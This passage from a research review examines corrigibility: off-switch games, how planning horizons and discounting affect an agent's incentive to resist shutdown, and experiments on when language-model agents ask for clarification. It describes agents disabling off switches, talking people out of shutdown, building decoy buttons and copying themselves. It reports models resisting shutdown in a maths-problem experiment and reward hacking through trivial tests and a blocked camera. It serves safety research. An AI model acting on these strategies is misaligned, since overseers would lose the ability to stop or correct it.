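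His other objection applies to ordinary Bayesian agents too. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's verdict always reflects her true preference, she will approve the booking with probability 0.9, and its average value when she approves is 45, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be deceiving herself or answering strategically. If her verdict is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

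With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening to Alice and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Neth concludes that the analogy between the off-switch game and Good's theorem is weaker than it looked.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to someone who may give the wrong answer, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because the right reward function is so hard to write down, and the right prior may be just as hard. If an agent with a strange prior can ignore the off switch, its designers still have to get the prior right the first time. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, such as a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange.

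Neth's numbers also suggest that when people are nearly always right, designers can require deference at very little loss by the agent's own estimate, and gain protection against a bad prior. At a 2% error rate, an assistant that always deferred would lose only 0.3 out of 40. The loss is larger when people make frequent mistakes, as in Milli and colleagues' simulations, and designers then have to choose between obedience and performance.

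### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is rational, that she and the robot share the same payoffs, and that deferring carries no penalty. In its main example, a human wants her assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code for the job is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

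| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she allows it only on version 2.0, and they average 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. This plan averages 1.75, the best available, even though the assistant bypasses her half the time.

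Giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When she can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time, but when she can see the whole number, the best plan is for it to run one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, in which the assistant decides some cases alone.

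The assistant could tell her what it knows. In the original example, if it says which type of code it has and then waits, she can allow exactly the two combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best plans. But they also show that a little communication can be worse for deference than none, because adding a single message to a limited set can change the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. This limitation is likely to matter in practice, since an agent that has read thousands of documents can't pass on everything it knows in a short summary.

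Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant's avoiding the switch can be a concern even if it does so only when this gives the human a higher payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, if she also values being consulted before anything runs on her computer, she may not choose the plan that averages 1.75.

### When deferring takes the human's time

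Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for each message. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. Letting her choose requires one more message, which reduces the payoff further.

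If deferring carried no penalty, a robot that knew a rational human's preferences exactly would lose nothing by deferring to her. With any penalty, however small, it never defers, because it can't learn anything new from her verdict. For an uncertain robot, the rule is the same as for a query with one decision at stake.

Whether a robot defers therefore depends on how it represents its beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 humans who each sent 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, even though that estimate could be wrong. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and rough approximations of that uncertainty led to nearly the same decisions as more exact ones.

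Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values the off switch not to penalise messages. I doubt that this is the best remedy, because her time is valuable whether or not the robot counts it, and a robot that gave it no weight would interrupt her constantly. Their model also treats any robot that doesn't defer as having disabled its switch, although an agent that acts without asking can still stop when told to. Unlike announcing every action, a working switch takes none of her time until she uses it. A designer can therefore let the value of her time decide how often the robot asks, and separately require it to obey the switch regardless of its estimate of what she wants.

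## Whether short horizons weaken or strengthen corrigibility

Corrigibility covers several behaviours, and a short horizon affects each one differently. It discourages an agent from seeking correction that takes time or effort, for example by interrupting someone to check a plan, because an agent with few decisions left has little use for the answer. It has no effect on whether correction is worth accepting when it takes neither, as when someone offers a verdict unprompted. It usually makes resisting shutdown or an override less attractive, because the agent has little to gain by escaping human control.

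### One verdict for every decision

The running example can illustrate all three. The agent is 70% sure that the human wants an action, and acting on its own judgement is worth an average of 4 minutes per decision. Suppose N decisions depend on the same preference, and a single verdict from her binds the agent for all of them. The verdict is wrong with probability e, whatever her preference. As in the one-round game, deferring changes the value of each decision by 10 × (0.3 − e) minutes compared with acting alone. Over all N decisions, it changes the total by

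N(3 − 10e).

If the verdict takes none of her time, the agent should accept it when e is below 0.3 and would rather avoid it when e is above 0.3. The horizon changes the stakes but not which choice is better.

Now suppose e is 0.1 and the verdict takes 12 minutes of her time. Deferring gains 2N − 12 minutes, so the agent defers only if N is more than 6. If e is 0.4 instead, a binding verdict loses an average of N minutes. An agent that can bypass her by giving up 12 minutes' worth of other work will do so only if N is more than 12.

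| Decisions left (N) | e = 0.1, deferring takes 12 minutes | e = 0.4, bypassing her takes 12 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Acts alone (deferring would lose 2) | Accepts the verdict (bypassing would lose 7) |
| 10 | Defers (gains 8) | Accepts the verdict (bypassing would lose 2) |
| 20 | Defers (gains 28) | Bypasses her (gains 8) |

A short horizon therefore stops the agent from usefully deferring to the reliable human and from resisting the unreliable one. With between 7 and 12 decisions left, the agent consults the reliable human and doesn't resist the unreliable one. This range exists only because bypassing the unreliable human is fairly hard. If it took 3 minutes, the agent would bypass her with as few as four decisions left, but would still need at least seven left to consult the reliable human.

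The agent may also hear her verdict before it decides whether to resist. When e is 0.4, a "no" lowers its confidence that she wants the action only from 70% to 61%, and acting is still worth about 2.2 minutes per decision. It would give up 12 minutes to override her with as few as six decisions left. When e is 0.1, a "no" lowers its confidence to 21%, so it has no reason to override her, however many decisions remain.

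Advice works differently because an ideal agent can ignore it, so the agent never has a reason to avoid advice that takes no time or resources to get. When the human only advises, a shorter horizon therefore makes the agent ask less without making it any safer.

### Why patience gives an agent more reason to resist

In the example, the agent is still unsure what the human wants. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overridden. For such an agent, people's power to stop it is only a risk to the goal. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare doesn't remove the problem. That goal rules out killing people, but the agent could still keep them from ever using their veto without harming most of them.

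The size of this risk depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose an agent is certain that each of its actions saves 10 minutes, and before each decision there is a 1% chance that someone shuts it down for good. Over 10 decisions, it expects to lose about 5 minutes to shutdown. Over 100 decisions, it expects to lose about 372 minutes, because an early shutdown prevents many more decisions. If disabling the switch used up 12 minutes, only the agent with the longer horizon would do it.

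Thornley (2024) proves more generally, in *The Shutdown Problem*, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed.

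Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, he argues, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. If it also doesn't care about an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the next step and discover 101 instead. With a discount factor γ, the most it would give up for that one extra step is 101γ facts. If it could then continue forever at the same rate, the most it would give up is 101γ/(1 − γ):

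| Discount factor γ | Most it would give up for one extra step | Most it would give up to continue forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,999 |

The theorem also covers agents that prefer to be shut down, which will make sacrifices to get the button pressed. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but warns that less patient agents are less useful. Each action begins a new step, so an agent with no patience would ignore everything after its next action. A moderately patient agent would be safe only if people could always ensure that tampering with the button required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

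He also doubts that developers can rely on training agents to dislike tampering. An agent that learns not to block a person's path to the button might still talk them out of pressing it, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Developers can train against each method they think of, but a patient agent has more reason to look for methods they missed.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's agents haven't received a request to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want should take it into account. In the running example, this reply works when the human is wrong 10% of the time, because a "no" then changes the agent's mind. It fails when she is wrong 40% of the time, or when the agent's goal gives her wishes no weight.

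### Whether most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. Shutting down usually closes off nearly all of them. The result covers every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, but the strength of the tendency can still depend on γ, so impatience may still offer some protection.

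Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, where it can stay forever. Each place, including the shutdown state, has a random reward. If the agent's discount factor γ is close to 0, it compares shutdown only with the hallway and prefers shutdown half the time. If γ is close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms and prefers shutdown only a quarter of the time. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the discount factor also affects what kind of power an agent seeks, as greedy agents may gather power that is useful soon and far-sighted ones may gather power that is useful later.

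Thorstad also discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that applies only when γ is close enough to 1. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in an unfamiliar situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes another choice better. If training is equally likely to produce either reward function, the agent has at most an even chance of favouring shutdown, and that chance falls as the number of such states grows.

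Thorstad objects that training doesn't leave behaviour in new situations to chance. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against Turner and colleagues, that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. These are strong objections to using the theorems to predict what trained models will do. They have less force against Thornley's result, which concerns how patience affects a single agent's preferences.

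### A known end date does not make an agent short-sighted

A designer can shorten an agent's horizon by setting an end date or by lowering its discount factor. These have different effects, because an agent with an end date may still value what it could do afterwards. Suppose the agent in the running example is about to make its last decision before retirement, and nobody else will do the work after it retires. By giving up 12 minutes' worth of work, it could avoid retirement and continue indefinitely. If it doesn't discount, four further decisions worth 4 minutes each would more than make up for the loss.

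If the agent does discount, the further decisions are worth 4γ/(1 − γ) minutes, which is more than the 12 minutes needed to avoid retirement only if γ is above 0.75. An agent with γ = 0.7 therefore accepts retirement, and one with γ = 0.8 does not. Over an endless future, a 12-minute question is also worth asking only if γ is above 0.75, so with these numbers every agent patient enough to ask also avoids retirement. If avoiding retirement took 40 minutes, agents with γ between 0.75 and 0.91 would ask questions and still retire.

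A known end date can also weaken the incentive to behave well. Suppose the agent could gain 5 minutes by ignoring a verdict, but the human would notice and take away its remaining decisions, each worth 4 minutes. With two or more decisions left, the agent would lose at least 8 minutes, so it obeys. With one or none left, it would lose at most 4, so it ignores the verdict. If there were always a 90% chance of another decision, the agent would expect nine more at every point. Ignoring a verdict would then always lose it 36 minutes on average, so it would always obey. An uncertain end date therefore makes this deterrent more dependable.

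The consequence horizon also matters. In the case where the human is wrong 40% of the time, an agent on its last decision has little reason to bypass her if the effects end immediately. But if the decision sets up a report that she will receive for 50 weeks, the agent estimates that following her verdict would lose an average of 50 minutes. It would then give up 12 minutes to bypass her, even though its decision horizon is one.

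Having agents count each other's decisions, the earlier remedy for asking too little, can make them more likely to resist being overridden. If a thousand agents with one decision each do this, each has more reason to ask, but also a reason to resist an override that would apply to all thousand decisions. Designers who lengthen the horizon in this way need some other protection against resistance.

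Language models have sometimes resisted an imminent shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models that have since been replaced, OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, although resisting would only let them finish the list. Google DeepMind researchers then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. The original behaviour may therefore owe more to unclear instructions than to self-preservation, but it shows that a short remaining task doesn't guarantee compliance.

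### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Short-sightedness can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a toy experiment in which a planning agent with a discount factor γ of 0.4 or less earned a total reward of 792. With γ of 0.6 or more, it earned 33,000. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the low-reward and high-reward plans. In an environment like this, a designer can't get moderate safety and moderate performance by choosing a moderate γ.

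In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid some of this loss by leaving long-term judgement to an overseer. Their training method rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later. Training improves each action separately, as if γ were zero. The overseer may use any forecast, but her score must not depend on what the action actually led to.

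An agent trained to maximize only its immediate reward provably has an incentive to control only the present state and the reward for its present action. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, which would include whether someone later turns it off.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct output, so trivial code would pass. An agent trained with the new method scored lower on the training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In a simulated grid, an agent given ordinary training learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice. The new method prevented this too.

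This method could also get myopic agents to ask. With ten decisions left in the running example, a myopic agent would normally count only the 3 minutes that an answer saves now. But an overseer who knows about the other nine decisions can score the question at its full net gain of 18 minutes, and the agent will ask. Whether the agent seeks correction then depends on the overseer's horizon rather than its own.

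An agent trained with this method can still mislead the overseer within a single step, because it gains immediately from her approval. Multi-step cheating can also return if her approval depends on outcomes. Even without an incentive to cheat, a model may do so for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training. And the agent won't learn a strategy whose merit the overseer can't recognise, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore intended the method for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

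### Keeping foresight without a reason to survive

Hudson's corrigibility transformation also sets the discount factor to zero, but it accounts for the future through the agent's own estimates. It first lets the agent ignore, without penalty, any request to stop, so the agent has no reason to use resources to disable its off switch. It then changes the rewards so that the agent prefers to obey those requests.

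Suppose an agent values completing an action at 10 and loses 2 if it unplugs its off switch first, and the human will ask it to stop. The new goal rewards each choice with the value the agent would expect under the original goal if it ignored requests, plus a bonus of 1 for obeying them.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone and ignore requests | 10 | 10 |
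| Unplug the switch and ignore requests | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch and obey requests | 8 | 9 |
| Leave the switch alone and obey requests | 0 | 11 |

With any positive bonus, the agent now does best to leave the switch alone and obey. The estimates behind the rewards can cover the same horizon as the original goal, so the agent can still carry out long plans. But it receives the whole reward for each action immediately, and staying on earns it nothing extra. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests a change. The proof covers any original goal that gives no value to preventing changes for its own sake.

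The agent must have a real option to refuse, which a cautious designer might be reluctant to provide. Interfering with the switch must also reduce the value the agent obtains. If unplugging it didn't, the last two rows of the table would both be worth 11 and the agent would have no reason to leave the switch alone. The performance comparison also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has.

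Hudson tested the transformation in two small simulated grids. In the first, the agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a target. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, while the other agents almost never behaved as intended. One alternative was to reward the agent for accepting changes. In the second grid, agents given a large reward for this sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit and looked for situations in which someone would correct them.

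The transformation makes an agent accept correction and leave the switch alone, but it doesn't make the agent tell people when they should stop it. Hudson notes that the original goal would have to include that. The transformation also can't reverse permanent damage done before a correction arrives.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, makes deference the highest of five ranked objectives. The agent earns +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. The objectives are weighted so that, in a single round, no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. The agent therefore waits however confident it is and however unreliable the human is. In the running example, it would wait even with one decision left, though a perfect verdict would take 12 minutes of her time to save 3 minutes.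 Leaving the value of information out of the decision makes deference more dependable, but the agent will interrupt people even when it isn't worthwhile.

The ranking is harder to maintain over many rounds, because the agent adds up its rewards. It could disobey once if this would let it earn more in later rounds, including the reward for deferring. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes this by requiring each of three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to be larger than

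2Bγ/(1 − γ),

where B is a limit on the total reward in one round. If the smallest margin is D, the formulas for the margins and the order of the weights require B to be more than 5D. The condition can then hold only if γ is below 1/11, which gives an effective horizon of at most 1.1 steps. The theorem therefore covers only agents that are already almost completely myopic.

Its limit on the probability of failure also rises quickly with the number of rounds. It is proportional to the error in the agent's learned objectives and planning, multiplied by

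1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …,

with one term for each round. At γ = 0.05, this sum is 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five. A violation in a late round costs a short-sighted agent very little discounted reward, so a planner that is only slightly imperfect may still commit one. Even small errors can make the limit useless after a few rounds.

Nayebi's proof that the human benefits from his design in a single round assumes that she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. His condition for many rounds is much stricter, because the agent must on average achieve the largest possible benefit in every round, which hardly any real task would allow.

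Short horizons make safety easier to check. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. However, a program can efficiently check for violations over a fixed, moderate number of steps. Whoever runs the check chooses this number, so the method also works for agents that plan further ahead, but its results cover only the steps tested.

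### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results to worse ones in runs of the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything it values to make a longer run more likely. It can care about results many steps ahead and still have no reason to extend its run.

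Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on two small language models in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). They trained the models to choose at random between the best short run and the best long run. In new tests, each model could accept a lower score for every possible run length in exchange for a better chance of a long run. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

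Thorstad objects that agents that are neutral about how long they run may give up a great deal of useful work. If one plan lasts two steps and another lasts five, a fully neutral agent chooses each half the time, even if it could achieve far more with the longer plan. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and measure usefulness only against what the agent could achieve in a run of the length it chose. The loss could be large for tasks where the agent's own choices determine how long it works.

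Neutrality about length also doesn't make the agent accept every kind of correction. The agent wouldn't give up 12 minutes to avoid being shut down, because that would only worsen its results for any given length. But a binding verdict on the N decisions in the running example leaves the number of decisions unchanged, so the agent would still have a reason to bypass the human if she is wrong 40% of the time and more than 12 decisions remain.

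## What language-model agents do

If an answer improves every remaining decision equally, its value should fall steadily as an agent works through a task. Gulati and colleagues measured how fast it falls for language-model agents. They removed one piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 versions of tool-use, office and coding tasks. The missing piece was the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint or some background knowledge. The agent couldn't ask for the missing text, but the experimenters sent it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needed with complete instructions.

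GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three kinds of task, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool-use ones. Each model had three tries at each task, and a task counted as solved if any try succeeded. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, compared with when the model never received the information.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
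| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, tool use | +40 | +38 | +10 | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Input, tool use | +24 | +13 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −8 |
| Goal, code repair | +37 | +40 | +35 | +21 | +35 | +25 |
| Input, code repair | +20 | +37 | +29 | +16 | +16 | +12 |
| Goal, office work | +8 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

In the tool-use tasks, a goal clarification was worth only 10 points 30% of the way through, compared with the 28 it would have been worth had its value declined steadily. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so three-quarters of the value was gone within six actions at most. Gulati and colleagues explain that early actions commit the agent to an approach, and it can't recover work based on the wrong goal. The agent should therefore count only the decisions it can still get right, as it should when a reply arrives late.

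Late clarifications were still valuable in code repair, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo a series of tool calls. The comparison is imperfect because some repairs normally took a single action, so all five clarifications arrived at the same moment for those repairs.

According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest support is an 8-point drop when inputs were clarified late in tool-use tasks, but that amounts to about two of 28 combinations of task and model. In code repair, late information about a goal, input or constraint was always better than none.

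### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions in the office sessions mentioned earlier, with 100 sessions for each model. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often and never more than once in a session, on average at the halfway point.

GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter, while Claude's were broader. Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show which style of asking is better.

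The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, but they compared the timing of questions in office tasks with value curves pooled across all three kinds of task. In the office tasks alone, supplying the goal partway through made no measurable difference at any point. The models asked late by the standard of the tool-use tasks, but asking earlier might not have helped in the office tasks.

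### Search, ask or keep working

An agent that lacks a detail can often look for it in old emails or records instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice. In each period, the agent can search or do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. It can also send a question, then continue searching or working until the person answers. If it finds the detail first, it withdraws the question.

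Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the detail. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and a search finds a recorded detail half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier ones fail, the second has a 21% chance and the fourth 8%. An agent with nothing else to do should search until a set number of searches have failed, and then ask.

How many times the agent should search before asking depends on how disruptive the question is. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty is 1 unit for each period of delay, 0.1 for a search, and 1 to the person for answering, and she is available half the time. If the penalty to her for being interrupted is at most 1.5 units, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

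After asking, the agent should keep searching while she is away as long as

chance that the search succeeds × (cost of her answer + expected cost of waiting for it) > cost of the search.

In the example, the agent should stop after five failures.

One might expect an agent with other work to ask later, since it can do something useful in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail, and one search is enough to find out. The interruption now costs 1 unit, and the other costs stay the same. The expected total costs are:

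| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask now, search only while she is away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

A search takes up a period that the agent could have spent on its other work. If the agent asks the person first and she is available, it can do that work while she answers. Having other work to do therefore changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises from 50% to 75% the chance that she has to answer. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using her time badly.

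### Several agents and one person

When several agents work for the same person, one agent's question can also delay the others. Suppose two agents cannot continue until she answers their questions, and she is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. She should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing her attention reduces the total value by 2 units.

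Agents can't solve this by ranking questions on urgency alone. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing detail by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third task.

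The Pairwise Coordination Policy calculates the lowest cost of each task on its own, then adds, for every pair of tasks, the extra cost of sharing the person. In each period, it chooses the actions that minimise the estimated total. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above at worst. On average, its cost was 18% lower than with always asking, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order.

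Most of this saving came from balancing searches against questions. The pairwise policy saved only 1.1% compared with a simpler policy that balanced them for each task separately and ignored the queue. The queue mattered more in larger simulations, where the saving over the simpler policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also gave a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, purchasing tasks that required choosing the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery deadline. It made all 640 choices correctly. But the policy decided when to search or ask, so the experiment doesn't show when the model would have done so by itself. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% compared with ignoring the queue. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

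In the model, answers are always right and an agent never acts on a guess, so the model can't show when an agent should stop asking and accept the risk of a mistake.

### Agents that estimate the value of help

Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information rule, in which the language model estimates what an answer would be worth, with three alternatives: asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident enough, and never asking. They tuned the alternatives separately for each penalty per question, while their own rule needed no tuning. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on their animal and diagnosis tasks.

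| Cost per question | Score with the value-of-information rule | Score with the best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest penalty for asking, the value-of-information rule scored 0.96 lower than never asking, which was the best alternative. With accurate estimates, the rule would never do worse on average than never asking, because an agent following it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of some answers. Looking only one question ahead usually makes an agent ask too little, but here the errors in its estimates had a larger effect. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses.

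Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand a problem to a stronger one partway through its answer. Let q be the stronger model's chance of being right, h the cost of handing over, L the loss from a wrong answer, r the number of steps left and s the cost of each step. Handing over is better than finishing alone if the small model's confidence is below

q − h/L + r × s/L.

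The last term makes the model more likely to ask when many steps remain, because finishing alone would take more work. But the formula leaves out a third option, continuing for a step and then deciding with more evidence. In a simulation with 40 steps, the formula's threshold started at 83% confidence, and the model handed over 68% of problems. The optimal threshold stayed at or below 8% until the last step, where it jumped to 75%. With this threshold, the model handed over 40% of problems, and the share of correct answers rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. A longer horizon can make an agent either more or less likely to ask, depending on how much work continuing takes and how much evidence it is likely to provide.

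Shaikh then tested real models on 257 short programming problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the problems alone, and the larger one solved 80.9%. When the smaller model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer, the pair solved 74.7%.

The two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many failing answers early. But a token from the larger model takes more computation, so the pair may still have used more computation overall. The test used a constant threshold, so the number of steps left didn't affect when the small model asked.

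Confident mistakes are the main danger for such a system. In another simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successes. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of problems instead of 47%. An agent that confidently misjudges what someone wants would likewise ask less often when it most needs to ask.

### Training a model to stop looking

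Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,200 simulated inventory, delivery and negotiation tasks. They then tested it on other kinds of problem, including one in which the agent paid to inspect options before choosing one.

The untrained model found an option worth 93 within its first two inspections but still inspected all 14. Deductions for the inspections totalled 134, leaving it with a net loss of 41. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, with 27 deducted, and chose the same option for a net gain of 66. It reasoned that further inspections would only reduce this gain unless it found a much better option, which seemed unlikely.

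Shen and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and the average improvement on such tasks was small. Across 100 tasks, training raised the mean score from 0.310 to 0.376, where 0 means doing no better than inspecting everything and 1 is the best result possible with hindsight. Training helped much more when the agent saw options one at a time and couldn't return to an earlier one, raising the mean score from 0.350 to 0.767. All of these results come from a single training run.

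The untrained model sometimes stopped looking too early as well. In one task, it wrote that it needed to learn the items' true profits, inspected four of the eight and then started buying. In another, which lasted seven periods, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three, as if its horizon were much shorter. The trained model planned for all seven periods.

### Whether the remaining horizon matters

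Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the "horizon task" in 2014 to test whether people respond to their horizon. Participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which controls what each participant knows. The participant then makes either one or six free choices. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that only the longer game rewards exploration, so a difference between the two games in the first free choice shows the effect of the horizon.

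People explore more when they have more choices left. Some of this is directed exploration, in which they pick an option because they know less about it. In a related task in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, participants with a long horizon chose less familiar options more often and the best-looking option less often.

People's choices also become more random when the horizon is long. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks to about 1.27 million trials from 1,392 participants to look for hidden patterns, but long-horizon choices remained harder to predict than short-horizon ones. How steeply people discount the future seems to be related only to directed exploration, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*.

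*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested how well Llama models and Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices, predicted people's choices in the horizon task. A model can score well by imitating how people respond to the horizon, so the score doesn't show whether the model would take account of its own remaining decisions.

Other tests of language models mix the effect of the horizon with the effect of learning. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models explored more than people at the start of a bandit problem and less towards the end. An agent would explore less over time if it counted its remaining rounds, but also if it thought it had learned enough. In the version with four options, the payouts kept changing, so there was still something to learn later.

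Giving models more chances to explore doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that explored first and then used the best option beat the models at every budget tested. A small Qwen model searching for the highest point on a hidden landscape often settled near a lower peak and spent most of its remaining queries there.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar failure. Agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. In most runs, they settled on one within the first few rounds and almost never tried the other again. They often settled on the worse one, although a few more trials would have used little of the 50-round horizon.

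Training on bandit problems improves models' scores, even over horizons six times longer than those in training. However, *When Greedy Wins* (2025) links the improvement to better ways of exploiting what the model already knows, so a high score over a long horizon doesn't show that the model explores more because it has more rounds left. More reasoning may not be enough to make models explore this way either, since *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that it greatly improved how models used evidence but only modestly improved how they gathered it.

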